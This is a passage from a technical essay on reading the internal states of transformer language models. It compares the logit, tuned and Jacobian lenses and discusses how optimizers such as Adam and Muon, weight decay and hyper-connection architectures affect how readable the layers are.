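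*Dropout* is another possible explanation. It randomly sets some of a network's intermediate values to zero during training, so that the network has to work without them. EleutherAI apparently trained GPT-Neo without dropout. In Li and Papyan's image classifiers, skipping random blocks during training strengthened the alignment between blocks. This is only loosely similar to dropout, which normally removes single values rather than whole blocks, and the result doesn't show which tokens a lens would return.

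This natural experiment can't establish the role of weight decay, because the models also differ in size, vocabulary and, in most cases, training data. Establishing it would require matched training runs.

### The pull of the current token

Skip connections can make a middle layer harder to read. The residual stream at each position starts as the embedding of the current token, but training requires it to end as a prediction of the next one. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* that the skip path keeps carrying the current token forward after it is no longer useful.

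In Gemma-2-2B, which has tied input and output embeddings, the logit lens shifts from decoding mostly the current token to decoding mostly the next token around layer 17 of 26. This was measured on 1,000 Wikipedia passages by counting how often the top five tokens at each layer included the current token and how often they included the next one. In one passage, the state at "chord" decodes to "chord" or "chords" up to layer 10, to "itself" from layers 11 to 17, and to "into", the correct next token, from layer 18. At other positions, the middle layers decode to unrelated fragments of computer code such as "AddTagHelper". Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B show a similar shift at different depths.

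This is closer to the gradual transition that nostalgebraist expected in GPT-2, except for the unreadable stretch in the middle. Models with the same architecture can evidently drop the input after one block or keep it for more than half their depth.

To test whether the skip path gets in the way, Lys and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 12 layers and 150 million weights. In some of them, they multiplied the skip path by a factor α below 1 at a single layer:

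hₗ₊₁ = αhₗ + Fₗ(norm(hₗ))

Weakening the skip path at the first layer consistently improved the loss, which fits with GPT-2 discarding the input there. When the layer was selected during training, it was the last one, and accuracy on four text collections rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. Removing the skip path made training worse. The researchers also report that the learned version reduced the mismatch between input and output representations, so a slightly weaker skip path might improve direct readings.

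### A constant offset in GPT-Neo

In the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo, the average cosine similarity between two token embeddings is 0.96, compared with 0.225 in the smallest GPT-2. Nearly all of this similarity comes from one large vector that every embedding contains. The embeddings have an average length of 11.4, and their mean has a length of 11. Subtracting the mean lowers the average cosine similarity to about 0.002.

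Such an offset can make a reading wrong even if every layer uses the same coordinates. Each embedding is a sum m + d, where m is the offset and d is the part specific to the token. From the two lengths above, a typical d has a length of about 3. If we decode an embedding with the same matrix, ignoring normalization, the correct token's score rises by about 3 × 3 = 9 points because it matches its own d. But any token whose vector extends 1 unit further along the offset gets an extra 11 points. Decoding therefore returns the token with the longest vector, whatever the input. In GPT-2, by contrast, decoding an embedding nearly always returns the right token.

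A constant in the stream would have a similar effect at later layers, raising the same few tokens in every reading until some block removed it. That could explain why adding the last block to the lens helps somewhat with GPT-Neo. It's probably only part of the explanation, since a constant can't account for a change in the directions that represent each token.

### What the tuned lens corrects

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to address three faults of the logit lens. The most basic is that the logit lens sets the sum of all later blocks' outputs to zero, although the average of that sum may be far from zero. If later blocks add the same vector to every state, the logit lens leaves that vector out.

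To measure the resulting bias, they averaged the lens's predicted distribution and the model's final distribution over many positions in ordinary text. A perfect early estimate might be vague at each position, but its average should match the final one. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens gives a typical token about a sixteenth of the average probability that the model's final output gives it. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different ability, differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure. With a bias as large as GPT-Neo's, much of the change from layer to layer in a plain reading is predictable, so it can't be interpreted as the model revising its guess in response to evidence.

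The other two faults concern the directions in the stream. The few coordinates with extreme values do not appear equally in all layers. In Pythia 12B, two such outliers appear at layer 4 and dominate most statistics from then on. The covariance matrix of the states at each layer, which records how much each coordinate varies and which ones vary together, also changes. With the outliers removed, these matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew. The last layer often differed sharply from those just before it, which is especially bad for a lens that treats every state as if it came from the last layer.

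The tuned lens decodes Aₗhₗ + bₗ, where the constant bₗ corrects for the bias and the matrix Aₗ for the drift. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and minimizes the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. For a stream of 1,600 dimensions, each Aₗ has 2.56 million entries, while a new unembedding for GPT-2 would have about 80 million per layer. Belrose and colleagues started every Aₗ at the identity, so the lens began as the plain one, and trained it for 250 steps. The trained lens had much less bias than the plain lens and predicted the text better in every model family they tested.

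They then tested how much the maps depend on depth by applying one layer's map to another layer's states. The resulting increase in prediction error, which they call the *transfer penalty*, was small between neighbouring layers of Pythia 12B. The penalty was larger between layers whose covariance matrices differed more (rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and matrix similarity). This is the main evidence for basis drift. A single sudden change of coordinates would have produced two groups of layers, with low penalties within each group and high penalties between them.

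However, this evidence could have explanations other than a change of coordinates. Covariance also changes when layers hold different content in the same coordinates. And because the tuned lens is trained to match the final output, its map for layer 10 can include an estimate of what layers 11 onward usually add. The map might then transfer badly to a later layer because less computation remains there, even if every direction still has the same meaning.

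A tuned lens can also score well while using very little of the state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens did better than the plain one almost entirely because of its constant b. Without b, the two gave nearly the same readings. Predicting common tokens everywhere can score well when the state is hard to decode, but it reveals nothing about the state. The near-identity matrix in these layers also isn't good evidence that the basis is stable. If Gurnee and colleagues started their matrices at the identity, as Belrose and colleagues did, the matrices might have stayed close to it because training found no improvement.

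In later layers, the tuned lens has the opposite problem and returns the answer too soon. When a prompt requires the model to identify Mars and then give its colour, the lens returns "red" from 38% of the way through the network, displacing the intermediate answer, "Mars". The lens has learned which final outputs usually follow from such a state, whether or not the model has computed them yet.

Some tuned lens results are harder to dismiss. Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affect the tuned lens's output at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, erased each one from the state, and let the model continue. Directions with larger effects on the lens's output also tended to have larger effects on the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89). In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) applied tuned lenses to three models that answer questions about images.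 They asked whether an object was present and recorded only the scores of the top two tokens at each layer, in practice "yes" and "no". Simple classifiers could recover much of the information about the image from these scores, including properties they hadn't asked about. So the lens output can carry a lot of information about a state even when the top token is just the expected answer.

### What the Jacobian lens adds

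The Jacobian lens uses average derivatives where the tuned lens uses correlations, so it isn't optimized to match the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues usually average over a thousand sequences of 128 tokens, but about ten sequences are enough for the lens to beat the other two lenses on Sonnet 4.5.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, explains the advantage of using a derivative over a map fitted by regression. The regression estimates what the final state usually contains when a concept is present, including anything later blocks tend to derive from that concept. The derivative mostly leaves out those further steps because it estimates the effect of slightly increasing the concept.

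A small example shows how much a regression and an average derivative can differ. Let x be 1 if the state contains "Mars" and q be 1 if the text asks for a colour, with both 0 otherwise. A later block adds ReLU(x + q − 1.5) times the vector for "red", so it adds 0.5 times that vector if both are present and nothing otherwise. Suppose Mars appears in one context in a thousand, and a fifth of those contexts ask for its colour. In a regression, "red" is higher by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 on average when "Mars" is present. The derivative with respect to x is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so its average over all contexts is only 0.0002. The Jacobian lens therefore gives almost no weight to the step from "Mars" to "red", while "Mars" itself passes along the skip path with a derivative of 1.

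Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. They scored each lens by how high it ranked this concept at its best layer. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets, with a modest lead over the logit lens on questions with two factual steps and a substantial lead on arithmetic, rhymes, misspellings and text in other languages. The tuned lens scored lowest overall.

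The directions the Jacobian lens finds also have more influence on the model's output. On the two-step questions, erasing its direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as erasing the direction from either of the other lenses. Swapping one concept for another along its directions was also more likely to change the answer to the one that matches the new concept.

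The order is reversed for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens does best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens does worse than the logit lens through most of the network. So a layer can be readable in one sense and not the other. In the later layers of Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens still recovers many of the same intermediates as the Jacobian lens, and the two increasingly agree. The Jacobian lens helps most roughly 38 to 58% of the way through the network, where the logit lens often returns fragments.

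An average derivative also has limits. If a direction pushes the output one way in half of all contexts and the opposite way in the other half, its average effect is zero, however important it is in each context. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, express this as a product. For a direction v of length 1,

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_position(v) · ρ_context(v)

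Here a(v) is the average size of the effect on the final state. The other two factors run from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions and across contexts. The lens favours directions for which the product of all three factors is large, and in four open models its directions scored higher than random ones on each factor. None of the factors depends on how much the states vary along v. This may explain why the part of the state that the lens decomposes into words accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the models Gurnee and colleagues studied. A Jacobian reading can therefore succeed even when most of the state is unreadable.

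Averaging can also mix positions where the model does different things. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) addresses this by sorting each layer's states into eight clusters and averaging each cluster separately.

### Where the Jacobian lens helps

The Jacobian lens also outperforms the logit lens on models from outside Anthropic. Nanda reports replicating the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. In the online tutorial *The Jacobian lens*, a run on the same six prompt sets also favours the Jacobian lens on every set; on misspellings, it scores 0.781 and the logit lens 0.432. The evidence from Minerva-7B is weaker. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) counts how often each lens detects an answer that the model suppresses. Overall, the Jacobian lens detected four answers that the logit lens missed, and the logit lens detected none that the Jacobian lens missed.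 If the lenses were equally good, a 4–0 split in either direction would have a one-in-eight probability. In the early layers, each lens detected some answers that the other missed.

On 60 test prompts, the logit lens ranked GPT-2's eventual next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers compared in the smallest model and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. In the smallest model's early layers, the Jacobian lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens never had a median rank worse than 43.

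Next-token prediction is an unfair test of the Jacobian lens, which does badly at it on Sonnet 4.5 too. But the lens also lost on tokens one to five places further ahead, which it should be good at predicting. The fits used 30 to 150 sequences, while ten were enough for Sonnet 4.5. Leaving the first 32 positions of each sequence out of the average improved the lens's typical early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400, but it still lost at every layer. The improvement suggests that a few unusual positions had distorted the matrix.

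These tests suggest that when a model's layers already use the same coordinates as its output, the identity matrix is hard to improve on, and an estimated correction can add more error than it removes. The Jacobian lens may still be useful on GPT-2, because the tests didn't check whether it finds intermediate concepts that don't appear in the output.

### Shared directions from reuse

The lenses show that trained models often store concepts in directions related to the words for them, but they don't explain why. Skip connections make it easy to keep a direction once it exists, and weight decay may discourage blocks from rotating it. Neither explains why a concept should have one consistent direction, or why that direction should resemble that of an output token.

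Nanda suggests that the cause is reuse. In the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves facts about Jordan at his surname, before it processes the word "sport". It therefore stores "basketball", "Chicago" and other facts together, and later parts of the network select the relevant ones. Many different inputs can lead to "basketball", and many later computations can use it. If each input represented the concept in its own direction, every later computation would have to detect all of those directions. With 20 inputs and 20 computations, the network would have to learn 400 pairings, compared with 40 links to or from a single shared direction.

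The argument also predicts exceptions. If only one part of the network writes a concept and only one part reads it, any direction can carry the concept between them, so we should not expect a general lens to find it.

Nanda tentatively attributes the resemblance to output tokens to training. Models often use a concept by outputting the word for it, either immediately or a few words later. Each training example adjusts only a few of the parts that write or read the concept, and much of the adjustment is arbitrary. But if the adjustments tend even slightly towards the output vector for "basketball", that tendency adds up across examples while the arbitrary parts mostly cancel. Suppose each of 10,000 updates moves the direction by 1 unit at random and by 0.05 units towards the output vector. The random movements add up to about √10,000 = 100 units, and the consistent ones to 500. The direction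 then has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the output vector.

Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence for reuse. The weights of many later blocks respond more broadly to the Jacobian lens's directions than to other directions in the stream. Nanda also notes that variants of the lens restricted to a single position beat the logit lens only slightly in their tests. Most of the gain comes from including later positions, which is expected if the model stores concepts for later use. Both findings are consistent with the theory, but neither shows that reuse creates the common directions. A direction might become widely used because it was already easy to read. A stronger test would vary how many tasks in a training set need the same concept, then check whether the concept's direction becomes more consistent as that number increases.

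Reuse doesn't explain why GPT-2 and GPT-Neo differ in readability, since they have similar designs, learned the same kind of task, and should both need shared directions for common concepts. The theory requires only that the layers that write a concept use the same directions as the layers that read it, and these need not exactly match the final layer's coordinates. It therefore explains fitted readability better than direct readability, and is compatible with the tuned lens's success on GPT-Neo.

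The theory predicts that in a plain network, the logit lens will fail where the Jacobian lens succeeds. Let w be the output vector for "basketball". Training corrections reach layer l through the derivatives of all the later layers, which turn w into something like Jₗᵀw. In a residual network, one part of Jₗ is the identity, so the consistent part of the corrections at layer l includes w itself, and the logit lens may work. A plain network lacks this identity term. Each state still feeds many neurons in the next layer, so concepts should still acquire consistent directions, but these should line up with Jₗᵀw, which may look nothing like w. If the Jacobian lens also failed, either reuse would matter less than Nanda supposes, or the effect of each direction would vary too much between contexts for an average to capture.

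The prediction is less definite for networks with several parallel streams, because a concept needs a consistent direction only in the streams that the components using it read from. The kind of output a network produces should matter in any architecture. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that intermediate concepts take the form of words because a language model can produce only words, or because its inputs are mostly words too. If the first explanation is right, they predict that a language model that also generates images might develop a visual component among these shared representations, which a lens built from a vocabulary would miss.

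## How the optimizer and regularization shape individual units and features

The readability of individual units depends on the choice of axes, unlike what a lens reads out. A transformer's architecture hardly favours any particular axes for the residual stream, since one rotation shared by all layers leaves the output unchanged. However, the optimizer can favour particular axes, and Adam, the most common optimizer, does.

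### Why Adam depends on the axes

If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), gradient descent changes the weights in the ratio 3 to 1. Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by its own typical size, so its first step changes both weights equally. If we describe the same two weights on rotated axes, one of which points along the gradient, the gradient becomes (3.16, 0), and Adam moves only along that axis, as gradient descent would. Adam's first steps under the two descriptions point 27 degrees apart, even though the problem is the same.

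Muon, a newer optimizer, works on the gradient G of a whole weight matrix. We can write G as PΣQᵀ, where P and Q have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ lists how strongly G stretches space in each direction. Muon sets every nonzero stretch to 1 and uses PQᵀ as its update. In practice, it does this approximately, and to a running average of gradients. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes GR, the update rotates with them and becomes PQᵀR, so training takes the same course whichever axes we choose.

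*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) sorts common optimizers by whether rotating the coordinates before or after an update gives the same result. Gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo (an older matrix-based method) pass this test. Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor fail because each applies a nonlinear operation to one coordinate at a time. Adam passes only when the rotation is limited to reordering coordinates and flipping their signs. Weight decay doesn't change which optimizers pass, since shrinking every weight by the same fraction has the same result before or after a rotation.

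Singh also tested whether the difference matters in a transformer. An attention head's scores depend only on the product of its query and key matrices, so rotating both matrices together doesn't change the scores. He trained pairs of two-layer transformers that started as the same function but with differently rotated heads. Under gradient descent, the two copies kept computing the same function, up to rounding error. Under Adam, they differed after the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56%, so they had reached different solutions rather than rotated versions of the same one.

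### Outlier coordinates in language models

Adam's visible effect on a language model is a few residual stream coordinates with extreme values. In the model Elhage and colleagues studied, the residual stream has 1,280 coordinates, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them sometimes exceeded the study's outlier threshold.

To measure the effect without a threshold, the researchers used *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. If features point in random directions, a state's coordinates roughly follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. *Excess kurtosis* is kurtosis minus 3. If one coordinate out of 1,280 is enormous and the rest are near zero, the kurtosis is nearly 1,280. The model's states had kurtosis far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the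 axes. The extreme values therefore depend on the particular axes on which the model stores its weights.

The outliers don't seem to depend on LayerNorm's separate treatment of coordinates, since they remained when it was replaced with a version that lacks this property. When every block read from and wrote to the residual stream through the same fixed rotation, the outliers disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates in which the blocks compute. When each read and write had its own rotation, only slight traces of the outliers remained. The layers apparently reinforce one another's bias toward certain coordinates, which they can do only if they share those coordinates.

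Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers in the residual stream to Adam after ruling out other causes. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, tested this directly by training a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with two different optimizers. Excess kurtosis, a measure of outliers, rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent plus momentum. The second model was trained about 16 times as long to reach the same loss, so incomplete training doesn't explain its lack of outliers.

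That control matters because gradient descent often trains transformers badly. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), GPT-2 models had a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp and about 3 with gradient descent, but the model trained with gradient descent also predicted text worst. The paper therefore introduces OrthoAdam, an optimizer that separates Adam's rescaling from its choice of axes. OrthoAdam rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rescaling, and rotates the resulting step back. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million weights, OrthoAdam alone cut the kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 at positions after the first. Adding a second change, which lets attention heads attend to nothing, brought it down to 7.3, though the second change had no such effect by itself. With both changes, the model predicted text as well as the standard one. In a model with 1.4 billion weights,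 both changes together reduced kurtosis from 352 to 3.

So a model can have Adam's speed without outliers, though the axes may still contribute to that speed. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers worse when the parameter space is randomly rotated, but that some structured rotations do no harm or even help. The effect of a rotation seems to depend on which weights it mixes together.

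Adam is not the only source of outliers. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. They wanted to store the models' numbers in very low precision, which outliers make difficult.

| Training | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 |
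| Muon for the embeddings too | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and one of two architectural changes | 67 or 703 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and both changes | 0.04 |

Switching to Muon alone barely helped, because two other parts of the model still singled out the axes. One was the normalization, which multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. Park and colleagues replaced these scales with a single number. The other was the embedding layer, which engineers usually train with Adam even when they use Muon for the rest. Park and colleagues inserted a learned matrix next to the embedding and another before the unembedding, to spread any outliers over many coordinates. With both changes, excess kurtosis stayed near zero through a trillion tokens of training.

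*From Attention to Activation* found that using a single normalization scale doesn't remove outliers under Adam. The two results are consistent if either the optimizer or the architecture alone can produce outliers. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise traces new outlier coordinates to the learned scales, not to the standardization before them.

Weight decay may even worsen outliers in gated MLPs. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which long training with weight decay aligned the two matrices that read from the residual stream. A gated MLP multiplies their outputs, so an aligned pair roughly squares its input, and a value of 10 becomes about 100.

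Outliers are evidence that some axes are special, which is a precondition for unit readability, but they don't show that those axes have meanings. *From Attention to Activation* observes that the same coordinates are extreme whatever the text, and proposes that they are an artefact of the optimizer and represent no feature of the input. Caples and Neuhaus mention early, unpublished signs that learned features do line up with these coordinates. Few researchers try to read the residual stream coordinate by coordinate. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) assumes there is little reason to expect features to align with the stream's axes.

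### What a change of optimizer could remove

Developers already use Muon to pretrain large models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as examples, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) names Kimi K2, which used a variant.

If such a change only rotated the stream, the logit lens would return exactly the same tokens, and the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens could absorb the rotation into their matrices. Researchers also train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Rotating the dictionary along with the states would leave its fit unchanged. The rotation would only remove the special status of the stream's single coordinates.

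GELU acts on each neuron in an MLP separately, so the neurons have special axes whichever optimizer is used. Muon could still change what the neurons respond to.

An optimizer can also find a different solution, as Adam did in Singh's twin experiment. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained the smallest GPT-2 with Muon and with AdamW. Muon reached a slightly lower loss (2.974 against 3.010), and its weight matrices spread their effect over more directions. Their stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, averaged 115, against 66 for AdamW. The activations, especially the inputs to the layers, were much sparser with AdamW, meaning that a few numbers accounted for more of the total.

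Liu and colleagues suggest that Adam produces sparsity because it changes every weight by roughly the same amount. The most that a step can change any one output is then proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs. Muon's largest possible change is proportional to the Euclidean length of the input. Adam should therefore favour inputs whose absolute values have a small sum, and these tend to be sparse. When the researchers built two more optimizers on the same principle, the one that limited the sum gave sparse inputs and the other did not.

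Sparser activations might make units easier to read, since a neuron that is usually inactive is easier to label. But the sparsity measure also responds to outliers. For 1,280 coordinates of size 1, it equals 1, its least sparse value. Enlarging one coordinate to 50 lowers it to 0.60, although the other 1,279 are unchanged. Some of Adam's apparent sparsity could again be due to outliers.

The optimizer can also affect which features a network learns. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), gradient descent on a simple linear problem learned the largest component of the data first, while a simplified Muon learned all the components at the same time. In an image task where both a digit and an added pixel predicted the label, the network trained with Muon relied more on the pixel, while the network trained with gradient descent relied more on the digit. A lens could work equally well on both networks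 and still decode different content from each. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) is more favourable to Muon, but features can transfer well to new tasks without being in the format that the unembedding decodes.

To settle whether Muon reduces direct readability, one could train the same language model with Adam and with Muon to the same loss, then run the plain lens and the tuned lens on both. If the plain lens did worse on the Muon model while the tuned lens did equally well on both, Muon would have reduced direct readability. The argument about rotations gives no reason to expect this, but Singh's twins show that the argument covers only part of what an optimizer does.

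### Weight decay and memorized answers

Weight decay may also make a network more readable by influencing what it learns. A network can fit its training data by memorizing each answer or by learning a rule that produces them all. Weight decay can favour the rule, which a person can hope to understand, because it may need less total weight.

The best-understood case is a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after their sum is divided by 113. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer model with a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They used AdamW with a weight decay of 1, ten times the value typical for language models. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes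 through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed generalization known as *grokking*.

By then the network was adding numbers as angles on a circle. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around the circle, they are about 3.19 degrees apart, so 50 is at 159.3 degrees and 80 is at 254.9. These angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is the same position as 54.2 degrees, where the number is 17. This is the right answer, since 130 − 113 = 17.

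The model carries this out with sines and cosines. The embedding turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 360/113 degrees. The attention and MLP layers combine them with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the output matrices give each candidate c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. With the slowest clock, 17 scores 1 and its neighbour 18 scores 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. So the network uses five clocks that turn 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and 18 scores −2.

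Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing frequencies from the output. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse, while removing all the others improved it. Individual neurons were also readable. For 433 of the 512, a formula with a single frequency accounted for over 85% of each neuron's variance.

Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could follow its growth during training. At each stage, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs with those frequencies removed.

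| Passes through the data | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorizes the training pairs and makes no use of the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circular algorithm forms while accuracy on new pairs stays low, and the sum of squared weights falls |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized answers disappear, the sum of squared weights drops sharply, and the network generalizes |

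The sudden improvement came last, thousands of training passes after the algorithm had begun to form. Using less weight decay delayed the improvement, and without weight decay or another form of regularization it never happened.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) explains why weight decay would shift a network from memorizing examples to using a general rule. Suppose that memorizing takes one unit of squared weight per example and the rule takes 1,000 units regardless of the number of examples. Memorizing then has the smaller penalty at 500 examples, but the rule has the smaller penalty at the roughly 3,800 in Nanda and colleagues' training set, so decay gradually moves weight from memorizing to the rule.

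Weight decay seems to remove memorized answers reliably, but other evidence suggests it isn't the only way to do so. *Omnigrok* (2022) predicted that the time to generalize would be inversely proportional to the strength of the decay. On modular addition, networks with very little decay generalized sooner than predicted, perhaps because training itself has a regularizing effect. Nanda and colleagues also cite work in which grokking occurred with no explicit regularization.

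A logit lens does not measure the kind of readability that emerges here. The skip connection around this network's MLP is almost useless, since setting its contribution to zero left accuracy unchanged. A logit lens applied just before the MLP would decode exactly that contribution, so it would show almost nothing of the answer, even though researchers understand the network's algorithm almost completely.

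*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) applied the logit lens during grokking to transformers that learned to compare the attributes of two entities. More weight decay made them generalize sooner. But at one key position in the seventh layer, the lens could pick out the three possible relations (smaller, equal and larger) throughout grokking, so direct readability there didn't depend on the network having dropped its memorized answers.

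Weight decay also has less memorization to remove in most language models. They train on most of their text only once, so memorizing it does little to lower the loss, and D'Angelo and colleagues' GPT-2 model hardly overfitted even without decay. Removing memorization should matter more when developers repeat the same data many times.

An example closer to language modelling is that of *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* discusses transformers that first learned to use their prompts in this way and later switched to answers stored in their weights. Transformers trained with weight decay kept using the prompt. Induction heads are among the easiest transformer mechanisms to recognize, so weight decay preserved something readable here, though again in a small model. The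 choice of optimizer might have the opposite effect. In a synthetic language task, Liu and colleagues found that Muon tended to produce more rote memorization than AdamW.

### Regularization and superposition

A network that has learned general rules can still be hard to read one unit at a time if it stores several features in overlapping directions. A small calculation shows how weight decay can reduce this overlap.

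Suppose a feature has the value 1 in a fraction p of inputs and 0 in the rest. The network writes it into the state along a vector of length w and reads it back along the same vector, so it recovers w² in place of 1. If we ignore interference from other features, the average squared error plus the weight decay penalty is

p(1 − w²)² + λw²

This is smallest at w² = 1 − λ/(2p), or at w = 0 if that number is negative. With λ = 0.02, the network recovers 90% of a feature that occurs in one in ten inputs. It drops any feature that occurs in fewer than one in a hundred, because the penalty for representing it would be larger than the reduction in error.

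Suppose there are 100 features and 20 dimensions. Without decay, the network can gain by representing many of the rare features in directions that aren't at right angles to the common ones. If 80 of the features fall below the threshold, decay leaves 20, which fit at right angles. Each direction then has one meaning, but only because the network no longer represents the other 80 features. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, notes the same trade-off for another method, reducing feature sparsity, which forces a model to learn only the most important features. Widening the layers avoids that loss in toy models but takes more computation.

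Features can also have separate directions without being readable from single units. In two dimensions, features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are orthogonal, but each coordinate responds to both. Weight decay can't fix this because it has no preferred axes. Lining the features up with single units requires something that does, such as GELU or Adam.

Adam weakens the effect of decay on rare features. This is easiest to see for a weight that serves a single feature, such as an entry in the embedding of a rare word in a model with a separate unembedding. If the word appears in one training step in 10,000, its average gradient is 10,000 times smaller than if it appeared in every step. Adam divides this average by the square root of the average squared gradient, which is only 100 times smaller. Relative to a common word's update, the rare word's average update is therefore 100 times larger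 than under gradient descent. AdamW shrinks both words' weights at the same rate, so the rare feature has a much better chance of surviving. Increasing the decay in a language model could therefore produce less separation than the toy calculation suggests.

Dropout instead favors spreading a feature over many neurons. Suppose one neuron carries a feature of value 1, and training drops each neuron 10% of the time, scaling up the rest to keep the average the same. The variance of what later layers receive is 0.11, but it falls to 0.011 if ten neurons each carry a tenth of the feature. If the number of neurons is fixed, spreading features this way means each neuron has to take part in more of them. That should make individual units harder to read, but it wouldn't affect a lens, which adds up the outputs of all the neurons.

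These calculations concern idealized features, and there is less evidence from real networks. Researchers disagree on whether neurons with a single meaning help or harm a model's performance, and *Unboxing the Black Box* cites a study on each side. Penalties that organize neurons don't necessarily make them easier to interpret. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) examined a training penalty that makes neighbouring neurons behave alike, intended to produce something like the maps in an animal's visual cortex. The circuits responsible for particular behaviours became more concentrated, but single neurons were no more selective.

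## Architectures that widen, weaken or remove the skip path

The argument that skip connections keep all layers in one coordinate system depends on the skip path carrying each state forward unchanged. Engineers have started to alter that path to improve performance. DeepSeek-V4 runs several residual streams side by side, and Kimi K3 replaces the running sum with a weighted average of earlier outputs. Both models are large and widely used, so it matters in practice whether their middle layers can still be read.

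### Several streams in parallel

*Hyper-connections* (HC) give each token position n residual streams instead of one. If X is a table with one stream per row, each attention or MLP part F updates it by

Xₗ₊₁ = MₗXₗ + wₗF(rₗXₗ)

The weights in r combine the streams into the single vector that F takes as input. The weights in w set how much of F's output goes into each stream, and the n × n matrix M mixes the streams along the skip path. The model computes all three partly from the current state, so they can differ from token to token.

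The mixers multiply from layer to layer, which can make training unstable. If each one enlarged the streams by 10%, 86 of them would enlarge them about 3,600 times. *mHC* (2025) introduced manifold-constrained hyper-connections, in which the entries of M can't be negative and every row and column sums to 1, so mixing can't amplify the signal. The DeepSeek models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) use this version and satisfy the constraint approximately, by rescaling rows and columns in turn. *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) satisfies it exactly by building M as a weighted average of reorderings of the streams.

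Suppose there are two streams, (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the mixer keeps 90% of each and adds 10% of the other. The new streams are (1.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.9). Each coordinate has mixed only with the same coordinate of the other stream. The mixer multiplies X, whose rows are the streams, from the left, while a rotation of the feature coordinates multiplies it from the right, so applying them in either order gives the same result.

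Most of the coordinate argument therefore still applies. Each part adds the streams together before reading them, which makes sense only if they use the same coordinates. It also writes the same vector into every stream, with a different weight for each. In mHC, the sum of the streams behaves almost like an ordinary residual stream. Because the columns of M sum to 1, mixing never changes this sum, which is (2, 1) before and after the step above. The sum follows the standard residual equation, except that each output is multiplied by the total of the weights in w. A logit lens could decode it, although the later parts read other combinations of the streams.

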